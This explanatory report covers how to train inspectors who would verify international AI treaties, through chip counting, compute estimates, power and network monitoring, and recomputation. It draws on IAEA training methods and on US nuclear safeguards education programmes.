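# Training Specialists to Verify AI Treaties

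## What verifying an AI treaty would involve

Verification means checking whether a party to an agreement is doing what it promised. An AI treaty would contain promises about the development of advanced AI. States might agree, for example, to keep the training of new models below a certain size, or to tell one another before a large training run begins. Inspectors would then have to check whether states comply. An inspectorate is the national or international organisation that employs inspectors and sends them out. Nuclear and chemical arms control have had inspectorates for decades, along with courses to train their staff, so they are the obvious place to look for examples.

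### Chips, data centres and training runs

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers start with random weights, then repeatedly show the model text or images, measure its error and adjust every weight slightly to reduce that error. A training run is the whole computation that produces or substantially changes a model. Inference is using the finished model, for instance to answer a question.

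Training an AI model takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, much of which can be done in parallel. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for that arithmetic. Developers install tens of thousands of these chips in a data centre, which supplies the electricity, cooling and cabling they need. They connect the chips with fast links because chips training the same model must constantly exchange results.

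The size of a run is a product of four quantities:

operations = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × fraction of the peak achieved × time

As an illustration, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations if they ran at 40% of their peak speed for 100 days. If each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the site would need 140 megawatts throughout. A site with only 1,000 of the same chips would need 27 years to do the same work. Treaty designers care so much about hardware because an inspector who knows how many chips a site holds and how fast they are can work out the largest run the site could have completed since a given date, without reading any code.

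The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, summarizes the general case for checking computing power. Chips are physical, so a state can count them and restrict who gets them, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and share. Large training runs also need ever more chips. The computing power used in such runs had roughly doubled every six months for a decade, an increase of about a millionfold. Few firms can supply the hardware. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so an agreement that tracked chips from the factory onwards would need the cooperation of fairly few parties.

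Large training runs also leave traces while they are under way, such as heavy traffic between chips. Electricity use may be another trace. *AI needs trust*, a September 2026 commentary from the Lowy Institute, cites early results suggesting that patterns of power draw can help distinguish training from other kinds of computation. These traces are clearest when a very large run takes place at one site. They are fainter if a developer spreads the run over many small sites or finds a way to reach the same capability with less computation.

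### The claims a treaty might need checked

Treaty language tends to be too vague to inspect. A goal such as "humans must keep control of AI" has to be translated into a concrete claim that an inspector can check, such as "this site has carried out no run above 10^26 operations since March." *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint work by Chinese and Western researchers, treats this translation as a problem in its own right and cautions that the available verification mechanisms vary in maturity.

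The most basic claim to verify is where the chips are. A state declares how many chips of each type a data centre holds, and inspectors go and count them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, considers this feasible almost at once with current technology, provided that states agree to let inspectors in. MIRI's *Summary* of a 2024 paper on verification mechanisms compares such visits to those under the START nuclear weapons treaty. It is harder to be confident that no undeclared data centre exists. Smugglers may divert chips before anyone installs them, and a developer can rent capacity in a country outside the agreement.

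A treaty might also require that known chips are not carrying out a forbidden training run. Inspectors could not tell this from the presence of the chips, since most chips that run a finished model can also train a new one. If an operator claims that a site does only inference, inspectors would have to test the claim using logs, power and network measurements, or recomputation, which means rerunning a sample of the declared work to see whether it gives the declared result. MIRI concedes that indirect measurements are hard to make robust against an operator who tries to deceive inspectors.

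Other claims concern work that the treaty allows. A state may declare a training run and its size, or report that a model passed a particular safety test. Inspectors must then check that the description is true and that the model tested was the one the developer trained or released, because a cheat could submit a weaker one. This is the least mature part of the field. MIRI judges that evaluators cannot yet keep up with the capabilities of new models, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board considers current techniques for looking inside a model inadequate for proving anything about it to another party. An inspector might confirm that a test took place as described and still not know whether the model is safe.

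Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also at MIRI, proposed an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. A few people with a modest number of chips can do such research, so inspectors checking for it would have much less to measure than those checking the scale of training.

### Declarations, inspections and monitoring

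Verification usually starts with a declaration, in which a state or operator reports what it has and does. A declaration proves little on its own, but it commits the state to specific claims that can be shown to be false. In an inspection, inspectors visit the site and compare it with the declaration. Monitoring covers the time between visits, using cameras, seals, sensors or continuous instrument records.

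Three international bodies do verification work for nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna applies safeguards, which are measures to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague oversees the ban on chemical weapons and sends inspectors to chemical plants and weapons destruction sites. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), also in Vienna, uses a worldwide network of stations to detect nuclear explosions and prepares inspectors for a treaty that has not yet entered into force.

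*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of how the parts of AI treaty verification might work together. The United States and China agree to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. National law requires laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that would reveal tampering. A secretariat that both states govern compares these records with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the secretariat finds a discrepancy, it requests managed access, a visit under rules that let inspectors answer their question while the host protects unrelated secrets.

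Giving inspectors access risks exposing those secrets. Daley recalls the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each one was also an opportunity for espionage. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests. AI data centres raise the same difficulty, perhaps in a worse form. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, even a site's location or capacity could reveal strategically valuable information.

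Engineers have proposed chips that would report their own use in a form that is hard to forge, without revealing the model or its data. Such chips would reduce the need for a large corps of auditors. But the Board reports that some experts think developing them would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think it can't be done. Even if a sophisticated design worked, it would take some years to reach enough of the world's hardware. An early treaty would therefore rely heavily on people. A later one might need fewer of them at the chip racks and more who can examine the verification devices for hidden back doors.

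### The stages of a training pipeline

A training pipeline is the sequence that turns a recruit into an inspector whose findings an inspectorate is willing to stand behind. It has seven stages:

1. Entry. The inspectorate recruits people who already have part of the knowledge, such as data-centre engineers.
2. Introductory course. Recruits learn the treaty, the inspectorate's procedures and the limits of their own authority.
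3. Instrument training. They practise with the measuring equipment until they can use it correctly and recognise a bad reading.
4. Mock inspections. They inspect a real or simulated site where the exercise staff have planted violations.
5. Supervised fieldwork. They join real inspections under an experienced inspector.
6. Qualification. The inspectorate decides, on evidence, whether a trainee may work without supervision.
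7. Refreshers. Qualified inspectors return for training as skills fade and the technology changes.

Each stage takes time and loses some trainees. If, for illustration, four of the stages each lost a fifth of their trainees, an inspectorate would need about 122 recruits to produce 50 qualified inspectors. Supervised fieldwork would also be a problem for a new AI inspectorate, because its first trainees would have no experienced AI inspectors to accompany.

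### Where things stand in December 2026

The United States and China are holding talks on AI, but not on limits that an inspector could check. Beijing announced a new AI dialogue after the two presidents met there in May 2026. In September, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue, although their officials had already met on the subject in Geneva in 2024. A summit in Washington that month produced an agreement on a channel for handling AI incidents but no major breakthroughs (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). At talks in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for the technology to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The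 US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Others, including UN Secretary-General António Guterres, want something broader. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that cooperation should include common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He asked states to begin discussions, and allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges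 Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026) notes that he leaves office at the end of December.

A week later Britain's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the country's 2027 presidency of the G20. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the announcement from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four guardrails. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is to publish details of proposed international standards for discussion. The guardrail on independent experts comes closest to verification, but it concerns checks on developers and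 leaves open who would check states.

None of these steps creates an inspectorate or gives one a limit to enforce. The nearest existing institutions are national bodies that test models, and their powers are limited. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 Asia Society analysis, reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has more expertise in testing advanced models than any other part of the government. However, it works through voluntary arrangements with developers and does not control releases. The same analysis reports that China has no evaluator with clear authority. Australia has an office that deals with nuclear and chemical obligations and a separate AI Safety Institute, but the institute has no explicit verification mandate, and the Lowy Institute observes that nothing connects the two.

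### Whether to prepare people now

The argument for starting early is mostly about time. If governments met Guterres's deadline, they would have a framework by the end of 2027, but an inspectorate that began recruiting only then could not inspect much in its first years. People in the industry have also called for preparation. According to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development.

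It is also hard to see how two governments could negotiate inspection rights in data centres without people on each side who know what an inspection there could establish. The Geneva channel of 2024 ended after the change of administration in Washington, and the Asia Society blames this chiefly on its staffing by generalist diplomats and security officials without technical institutions behind them. That is one case, and a new president might have dropped the channel whoever staffed it.

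Countries may never agree to a treaty, and trained inspectors cannot make them agree. As Daley writes, "Verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists." If a large enough lead in AI gives lasting dominance, the country in front has little reason to accept monitoring that would warn its rival. Within industry, executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The agreement that a number of top executives signed with Trump in September relies mainly on self-regulation. The Asia Society expects a process of at least one to two years that leads to technical channels and narrow confidence-building measures rather than a single arms-control treaty.

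This weakens the case for building a full inspectorate now more than the case for training a small group. Even Daley's modest bargain, in which each side warns the other of large training runs, would need people who can check records against chips. MIRI notes that many of the same tools would help domestic regulators, though some would be excessive for companies that are less inclined to cheat than a rival state. A course tied to the threshold in one draft treaty could be useless within a year, but skill at counting accelerators, reading logs and judging power data would be useful under almost any agreement with inspectors and under a fair number of national laws.

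## Working out what the specialists must be able to do

A course designer needs a more specific description of the job than "can count accelerators and read logs". They need to know what the inspector will do with the logs, what counts as doing it well, and how much of this a recruit can already do. Nuclear power plants have long used the Systematic Approach to Training (SAT) to answer these questions, and the IAEA later adopted it for safeguards inspectors. SAT would suit an AI inspectorate too, although its first step, analysing the job, is harder when nobody has done the job yet.

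### From the job to the course

The IAEA's *Systematic Approach to Training for Nuclear Facility Personnel*, a guide from 2021, divides the method into five phases:

1. Analysis. A team breaks the job into tasks and lists the knowledge, skills and attitudes that each task requires.
2. Design. The team turns the list into training objectives and decides how to test each one.
3. Development. Instructors prepare the lessons, exercises and equipment.
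4. Implementation. They teach the course.
5. Evaluation. They find out whether trainees met the objectives and whether they then do the job well.

A training objective states the conditions under which the trainee works, the action to perform, and the standard for success. For example, an AI inspectorate might write, "Given the site's inventory and a scanner, check the identity of 200 chips within four hours and find every planted substitute." An examiner could not tell whether a trainee had met an objective like "Understand AI hardware." The objective also determines the form of the test. Written tests suit knowledge, and performance tests suit skills. The guide recommends oral tests for communication, attitudes and complex reasoning.

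The analysis also sets an entry level, because a course only has to teach recruits what they need for the job and don't already know. In 2001 the IAEA required recruits to have a relevant degree and at least six years' experience, so its instructors could assume a good deal of prior knowledge.

An article in the IAEA Bulletin (2001), by members of the safeguards department, explains why its training section adopted SAT from power plants. From 1991 the IAEA strengthened safeguards so that inspectors could look for undeclared nuclear material and activities as well as check what a state had declared. Inspectors needed new skills, and the section needed a more efficient way to teach them. SAT was already the recognised best practice for qualifying plant operators. Unlike a fixed curriculum, it let the section define the competences an inspector needs and then demonstrate that each inspector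 had them. The article gives no figures on inspectors' performance before and after the change, so it is better evidence of why the section chose SAT than of how well SAT worked. The IAEA (2025) still recognises SAT as one of several training models used worldwide.

SAT is expensive, and the 2021 guide advises against applying it in full to every post. Control room operators get a detailed analysis of every task, while finance staff get very little. By the same logic, an AI inspectorate would spend most of its effort on people whose mistakes could let a forbidden training run go undetected or lead to a false accusation. The guide also advises checking that training is the right remedy, since inspectors who misread chip labels because their scanner is poor need a better one.

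The analysis phase is the difficult one for AI, because a team would normally interview and observe experienced job holders, and nobody has inspected an AI data centre under a treaty. The guide offers a substitute, tabletop analysis, in which a panel of experts works through the job without watching anyone do it. For AI, the panel might include a data-centre technician, an engineer who has managed large training runs, a nuclear inspector and a specialist in defeating security measures. Their list of tasks would be an informed guess, and the inspectorate would have to correct it after the first mock inspections and again after the first real ones. The *Training* section of the US Code of Federal Regulations similarly requires operators of one kind of uranium enrichment plant to revise their courses according to how trained staff perform on the job.

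### What inspectors would do

The panel could build on *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which reduces the verification of large-scale AI to four questions. Did training and inference happen as declared? Do the declared models, data and code comply with the rules? Were known data centres used for anything undeclared? Are there hidden chips elsewhere?

Baker and colleagues then describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four questions. One uses security features inside the chips, another network taps, and a third sensors for quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence, which all depend on people. They note that a rational violator will cheat wherever detection is least likely. An inspectorate that trained excellent analysts of training records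 but nobody to look for hidden chips would therefore have wasted much of its money.

An inspector must count the chips and check that they are the declared ones, by picking racks at random, reading the identifiers and comparing them with a register. A plain serial number is weak evidence because a cheat can copy it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), the full MIRI study behind the summary mentioned earlier, Scher and Thiergart consider cryptographic identities stored in the chip, but they doubt that current chips could protect those secrets from a capable state. For now, an inspector would also have to know the hardware well enough to notice a board that doesn't match its label.

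An inspector returning to a site checks that each seal is intact and genuine, that the camera footage has no gaps, and that nobody has moved, swapped or rewired the chips. Inspectors would also check the inspectorate's own taps and sensors for tampering by opening a random sample of their enclosures. The host worries that a tap might contain a hidden transmitter, so its specialists would scan the devices and dismantle a few.

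IAEA inspectors already check nuclear facilities against their building plans, sometimes during construction, to make sure there are no hidden rooms or pipes. In a data centre, inspectors would look for space that could house an undeclared cluster, and for more power and cooling than the declared chips need.

Inspectors can use power data to detect a false chip count. Scher and Thiergart estimate that Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 1.3 kilowatts each, so a site that declares 20,000 of them should draw about 26 megawatts. If it draws 34 megawatts, the extra 8 megawatts could power roughly 6,000 more. Inspectors then have to find out whether the extra load comes from hidden chips, ordinary servers or older, less efficient hardware. Scher and Thiergart warn that mixed equipment makes the comparison difficult.

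Work on networks ranges from cabling to data analysis. An analyst might compare a sample of the traffic recorded by a tap with what the declared work should produce. A simpler approach is to limit the connections. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. Such a site can still answer users' text questions, but its chips cannot efficiently share a large training run. Inspectors could check the limit by tracing cables and testing switches, without seeing any code. But the limit would restrict some permitted work, such as generating images or video, and advances in distributed training might make it ineffective.

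If a treaty relied on security features inside chips, specialists would compare physical scans of a chip with its design and search for back doors. This is laboratory work for a few experts. Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies.

Interviewers need different skills, because they must question staff within an agreed scope and compare the answers with one another and with the records. Large AI projects employ so many people that secrets are not easy to keep. The published credits for GPT-4 list 287 contributors, and those for Google's Gemini list 1,254. Regular meetings with staff also give a potential whistleblower a chance to speak. A state could still confine a violation to a small, closely watched group, which might need fewer people as AI does more of the engineering.

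Finally, an analyst must put together the evidence on a whole country, comparing declarations and inspection results with satellite images, chip purchases, news reports and whatever other governments pass on. The IAEA calls this work state evaluation and trains staff for it separately.

### Which methods are ready to teach

Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of dozens of mechanisms. "High" means they knew of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means some innovation is still needed, but fewer than 200 experts could probably supply it in a year. Their time estimates cover both design and introduction. The right-hand column below is a proposal based on their ratings.

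| Task | Rating by Scher and Thiergart | What a course could teach now |
|---|---|---|
| Count chips and match identifiers | High, under 1 year | The whole task, on current hardware |
| Monitor what enters and leaves a site | High, under 2 years | Gate procedures, seals and cameras, adapted from nuclear practice |
| Check limits on links between groups of chips | High, 1–2 years | Tracing cables and testing switches |
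| Tell training from inference by power draw | Medium, under 1 year | Reading power data, and how operators could disguise a run |
| Review an operator's code | Medium, 1–2 years | Reading training code and logs |
| Rerun part of a declared training run | Medium, 1–5 years | Practice on openly available models |
| Interview staff | High, under 1 year | The whole task |
| Evaluate a model's dangers | Medium, 1–5 years | Confirming that a test took place as described |

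The ratings date from November 2024, and Scher and Thiergart had low confidence in most of them. They also assumed political will on the scale of the American response to the 11 September attacks. An estimate of two years means two years from when governments commit to building the mechanism. In early 2025, Baker and colleagues found that little or no work was being done on most of the technical problems they listed.

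A skill can be ready to teach even if the evidence it yields is weak. Interviewing is a long-established profession, but nobody knows how often an AI engineer under state pressure would reveal anything. Power readings are easy to take, but Scher and Thiergart suspect that a state could disguise training as inference by accepting, for example, a 20% slowdown. Trainees should practise on such disguised runs, or they will trust power readings too much. A course could omit how to use taps and secure chips that don't exist yet and still teach the computer security that inspectors would need to examine them.

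Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked at maturity from the institutional side. Krawec took 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looked for a counterpart to each in AI, both for the development of models and for computing power. The assessment covered technical difficulty, the need for international cooperation, political interest and the time required. Krawec discusses three of the tools in detail:

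- Open-source database: high feasibility. The IAEA's system gathers news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day and tags them by country and facility. Analysts then confirm or discard each item. Independent researchers could build an AI version without anyone's permission.
- Voluntary reporting: medium feasibility. AI developers already publish some information about their models, and they could add summaries of computing use, incidents and outside audits. This depends on their goodwill.
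- Hardware inventory: low feasibility. A data centre would give a central authority an itemised list of its chips, servers, memory, networking and cooling equipment. No authority has the power to demand one.

The last rating measures something different from Scher and Thiergart's "high" for counting chips, so the two don't conflict. Inspectors could learn to check an inventory now, but no institution could send them to do it. Country analysts, however, could start real work on public information before any treaty. IAEA analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day maintaining their entries, so trainees could do the same alongside their courses.

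AI may soon take over some of these skills. Baker and colleagues compare fixed software tests with human and AI auditors. Human auditors can follow up an odd result. AI auditors could do the same, and their memories could then be wiped of the host's secrets. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues were unsure when AI agents would be reliable enough for this. Agents have improved greatly since then, so it would be unwise to build a course around reading logs line by line. Inspectors would still need to understand the logs well enough to catch an agent's mistakes, and both sides would have to trust the agent.

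### A worked example: checking a declared training run

Suppose the panel has chosen the task "check that a declared training run was as described". The overall objective might read: "Given the operator's record of the run, the site's chip inventory, its power and network data, and time on a computer cluster that both sides trust, decide within ten working days whether the run was as described. Find every major planted discrepancy and make no false accusation."

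The table breaks this task into steps, following the IAEA's format. It is an illustration, and nobody has tested its pass marks. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights that the developer saves during training.

| Step | Knowledge | Skill | Pass test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the record for gaps | What a full record contains: code, data, settings, random seed and checkpoints | Spot missing or contradictory entries | Sort ten records, four of them faulty; find all four with at most one false alarm |
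| 2. Tie the run to chips | Chip types, identifiers and job logs | Match the run to particular racks and dates | Find the one rack whose log contradicts the inventory, within three hours |
| 3. Account for the computation | How model size, data and chip speed determine the length of a run | Estimate the operations in two independent ways and explain any gap | Solve five cases, each estimate within 20% of the true figure; name the right cause in at least four |
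| 4. Compare power and network data | How training appears in the data and how an operator could disguise it | Match the readings to the declared start, pauses and end | Find an undeclared run in a month of data, and mark an ambiguous stretch as ambiguous |
| 5. Recompute a sample | Why an honest rerun can differ slightly from the original | Choose segments at random, rerun them and judge the differences | Judge twelve reruns, three from altered records; find all three and reject at most one honest rerun |
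| 6. Look for forgery | How a cheat could invent checkpoints or split one run into several | Check that the first weights follow from the declared random seed | Find the two declared runs that are really one |
| 7. Question the operator and report | The agreed scope of questions and the limits of the evidence | Raise a discrepancy without accusing anyone, then write a finding | Conduct a mock interview, then defend the finding before two examiners |

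Step 3 shows why the tests must go beyond arithmetic. Training a standard language model takes about six operations for each weight and each token, a token being a word or part of a word. A model with 400 billion weights that trained on 15 trillion tokens would need

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

Suppose the site used 16,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, and ran them at 40% of that speed. The training run would have taken about 65 days. But according to the job logs, the chips were busy for 100 days, which is enough for 5.5 × 10^25 operations. The extra 1.9 × 10^25 operations would be enough to train a second model with about half as much computation as the first.

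The gap might also be innocent. Chips often repeat some operations during training to save memory, and Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared at 10^25 operations in which the chips actually performed 1.5 × 10^25. The same ratio here gives 5.4 × 10^25, which would explain nearly all of the gap. A good inspector would look for the relevant setting in the code and time a short segment to see whether the chips repeat that much work. The exam should therefore include an honest site and a dishonest one with identical totals.

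Step 6 deals with a different trick, in which a developer declares one long run as two short ones to stay under a treaty's limit. The second run continues from the weights that the first produced. Inspectors can detect this if every run must start from random weights that they can reproduce from a declared seed.

The pass marks for steps 5 and 6 would be the hardest to set. These steps depend on judgement, and the IAEA guide says that performance standards are most difficult to write for such tasks. Baker and colleagues also list detecting data and code designed to fool recomputation as an open problem. Examiners can test trainees only on forgeries that the exercise staff know how to make, so a pass would be weak evidence that a trainee could detect a state's best attempt.

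The table has no column for attitudes because the guide allows a team to define them for the job as a whole. The most important attitude for this job may be a willingness to report that the evidence is inconclusive when superiors want an answer.

### National or international inspectors

Those who pass could work for their own government and inspect its rival, or join an international staff. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a database of arms control agreements that shows what states have chosen before, covering 99 verification mechanisms from 1959 to 2015. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla et al., 2026) found that in agreements between two parties, the parties inspected each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms (95%). In agreements with more parties, they did so under 53% of mechanisms, while a body created by the treaty did the work under 26% and an existing outside organisation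 under 21%.

International bodies were responsible for about a fifth of all the mechanisms but for 9 of the 13 for challenge inspections, in which inspectors follow up a suspicion. They also had broader access to whole areas, while parties inspecting each other tended to examine particular items in depth. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), a second analysis of the database, found that international bodies used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of parties inspecting each other.

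These percentages describe what states wrote into treaties, not which inspectors caught more violations. Treaties often contain several mechanisms, so the sample is effectively smaller than 99. Both analyses also came from a research sprint in April 2026. Still, the difference between 95% and 53% is large and easy to explain. Two states can organise mutual visits, but a hundred states would need thousands of separate arrangements.

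What inspectors must learn depends on whether they work for one party to the treaty or for an international body. For thirteen years under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked the trucks that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors in such a post need to know one opponent's equipment, language and working habits very well. Under an AI treaty, an American team would study Chinese chips and data centres, and a Chinese team would study American ones. International inspectors would visit many countries, so they would need more general knowledge of hardware, a common procedure and practice with remote monitoring. They would also rely more on others for secret information. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies.

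In 1991 Argentina and Brazil set up a joint agency, ABACC, to verify each other's nuclear material. Brazilian inspectors visit Argentine facilities and Argentine inspectors visit Brazilian ones, but they act for the agency and follow its procedures. IAEA inspectors also apply safeguards in both countries. ABACC's training for its inspectors includes a course on seals, surveillance and related techniques that combines theory with laboratory exercises (ABACC, 2025). The United States and China could run a similar joint course, so that each side knew what the other's inspectors had learned to look for. The comparison is limited because Argentina and Brazil were ending a modest rivalry and neither had nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China would be exposing their most valuable technology to each other.

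Researchers disagree about where to begin. Chennery and colleagues would have governments oversee their own laboratories first and prepare an international inspectorate for later. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that a treaty with many parties needs a new organisation of its own. The disagreement matters less for training, because staff of a national regulator could learn nearly everything in the table above by working on domestic data centres. Either kind of inspectorate could later recruit them, though they would still lack practice working in a country that wants them to fail.

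### Generalists and specialists

Few people could pass all seven steps. For example, an engineer who can rerun part of a training run may be a poor interviewer, and a veteran nuclear inspector may never have read training code. An inspectorate can either give everyone basic training in every skill or train experts in different skills and send them out as a team.

Generalists are easier to deploy. A host will probably limit the number of visitors, and a team with a single expert on recomputation cannot do that work if that person falls ill or is refused a visa. Narrow skills also become outdated quickly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical weapons inspection rules of 1997 still largely hold. However, someone with a week's instruction in chip security will not catch a state that spends heavily on deception. But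 specialists are expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, against $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI developers.

The IAEA has recruited specialists from different disciplines and then given them shared training. In 2001 about a quarter of its inspectors had a background in nuclear physics or related sciences, a fifth in nuclear engineering, and 7% in other disciplines such as accounting and economics. All of them took the same introductory course, then more advanced courses after some time in the field.

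An AI inspectorate could do the same. Every inspector would learn to count chips, check seals, read a basic log, conduct an interview and write a finding. These skills would cover steps 1, 2 and 7 and a simple version of step 3. Smaller groups would then specialise in hardware security, in computation (steps 3 to 6) or in country analysis. Many of the hardware and computation experts could examine devices and records at headquarters, so a treaty that capped the number of visitors would not limit how many of these experts the inspectorate employed.

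## Finding entrants through universities and laboratory programmes

An inspectorate has to find engineers and accountants before it can train them together, and most of them will never have heard of the job. In 2008, the United States began teaching students about nuclear safeguards through the Next Generation Safeguards Initiative, a large government effort to bring new people into verification. Some students who were already studying nuclear engineering told the organisers that they had not known such careers existed. The initiative found plenty of interested young people but had much more trouble finding them work.

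### Are inspectors running out?

The initiative grew out of a fear of mass retirement. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation, finished a year-long review of the international safeguards system in 2007 and warned that many safeguards experts would soon leave. In *2013 Snapshot of NGSI Human Capital Development and Future Roadmap*, Scholz, Dewji and colleagues (2013) cite predictions that half of the IAEA's safeguards staff would retire between 2008 and 2013, and that the US national laboratories would lose a similar share of their experts by 2019. The laboratories develop methods and instruments for the IAEA and send it staff, so each loss would make the other worse.

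In 2009 the NNSA commissioned a study of the laboratories' safeguards workforce. The study, released in 2010, found that fewer than 20% of the specialists were 44 or younger and projected that more than 80% would retire or resign by 2024.

Some turnover over fifteen years is normal. In a workforce spread evenly between the ages of 30 and 62, about 47% would reach 62 within that time. The laboratories' forecast was much higher, but rough. *Safeguards Knowledge Management & Retention at U.S. National Laboratories* (Haddal, Jones and colleagues, 2017) breaks it down into the 41% of staff who were 55 or older and the 40% who were between 45 and 55. The forecast therefore seems to treat everyone over 45 as gone by 2024. Someone aged 45 in 2009 would have been only 60 by then, and Americans with advanced degrees tend to retire later than average. But the forecast also leaves out younger staff who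 quit, and people under 35 change jobs often.

The survey polled only people working on projects for one NNSA office and let them decide whether to call themselves safeguards specialists, as Reed, Mathews and colleagues (2010) point out in *Developing the Next Generation of International Safeguards and Nonproliferation Experts*. A physicist who built detectors for the IAEA might have answered "physicist" instead. This could help explain why a disproportionate number of the younger specialists in the survey had studied international affairs. Reed and colleagues also suggest a simpler reason, that nonproliferation graduates have far fewer other employers to choose from than engineers do.

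The NNSA began a second survey in 2013 to see whether its investment had changed the age profile. It seems never to have published the results, and Haddal and colleagues were still relying on the 2010 figures four years later. Public data therefore don't show whether the predicted exodus happened on schedule.

More recent evidence is mixed. Stimson Center's *Securing the Future* (2026) reports that government and private employers in American nuclear security are losing many specialists to retirement. According to *Workforce Studies* by ORISE, which also carried out the 2010 study, US universities awarded fewer nuclear engineering degrees in 2021 and 2022 than in any year for over a decade. But they awarded more doctorates in the subject in 2022 than in any year since 1966.

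Experience is probably scarcer than degrees. Many older inspectors learned their trade by negotiating the treaties of the 1990s or by searching Iraq for weapons after the 1991 Gulf War, and graduates today have no equivalent opportunity. Young people still want to enter the field, and applications to the NNSA's main graduate fellowship have risen sharply, as the figures below show. But there are too few people who have done the work and too few posts in which newcomers could learn it.

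### The 2008 pilots

The Next Generation Safeguards Initiative started with two summer pilots for 44 students. One taught measurement and the other policy and analysis. *FY 2008 Next Generation Safeguards Initiative International Safeguards Education and Training* (Dreicer, Anzelon et al., 2008) describes the pilots in enough detail for someone to copy them.

Texas A&M University and two national laboratories, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, ran the technical pilot for 28 students from a dozen universities. The students were already at the laboratories for the summer, most of them on other internship schemes. One NNSA office directly funded only seven of them. Each student worked full-time on a project with a mentor for about three months. On Tuesday and Thursday afternoons in June, they attended sixteen lectures on subjects such as nuclear accounting, statistics, cameras and seals, and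 the weak points of each type of plant. Students at Livermore watched by video link.

They then spent a week at Los Alamos working with nuclear material. They measured uranium enrichment, took readings from plutonium, used neutron detectors and measured heat output. On two mornings they did paper exercises in inspecting an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant.

The policy pilot took place in California at the Monterey Institute of International Studies, now part of Middlebury College. Sixteen participants of nine nationalities attended twenty lectures over two weeks and did two exercises. The lectures covered the law of safeguards, how it changed after inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme, and how the IAEA assesses a country as a whole. Four participants went on to two-month internships at Livermore.

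Many of the technical students asked for separate beginner and advanced classes because their knowledge varied so much, and for smaller groups so that everyone could use the equipment. The policy students valued their lectures but wanted more hands-on exercises, including one in evaluating a state, and more attention to current issues. The following year, according to *International Safeguards Technology and Policy Education and Training Pilot Programs* (Dreicer, Anzelon and colleagues, 2009), the organisers cut the Monterey course to one week, put the basics online for students to learn beforehand and built the week around a mock state evaluation. They also mixed policy and technical students, and admitted thirty of the fifty applicants.

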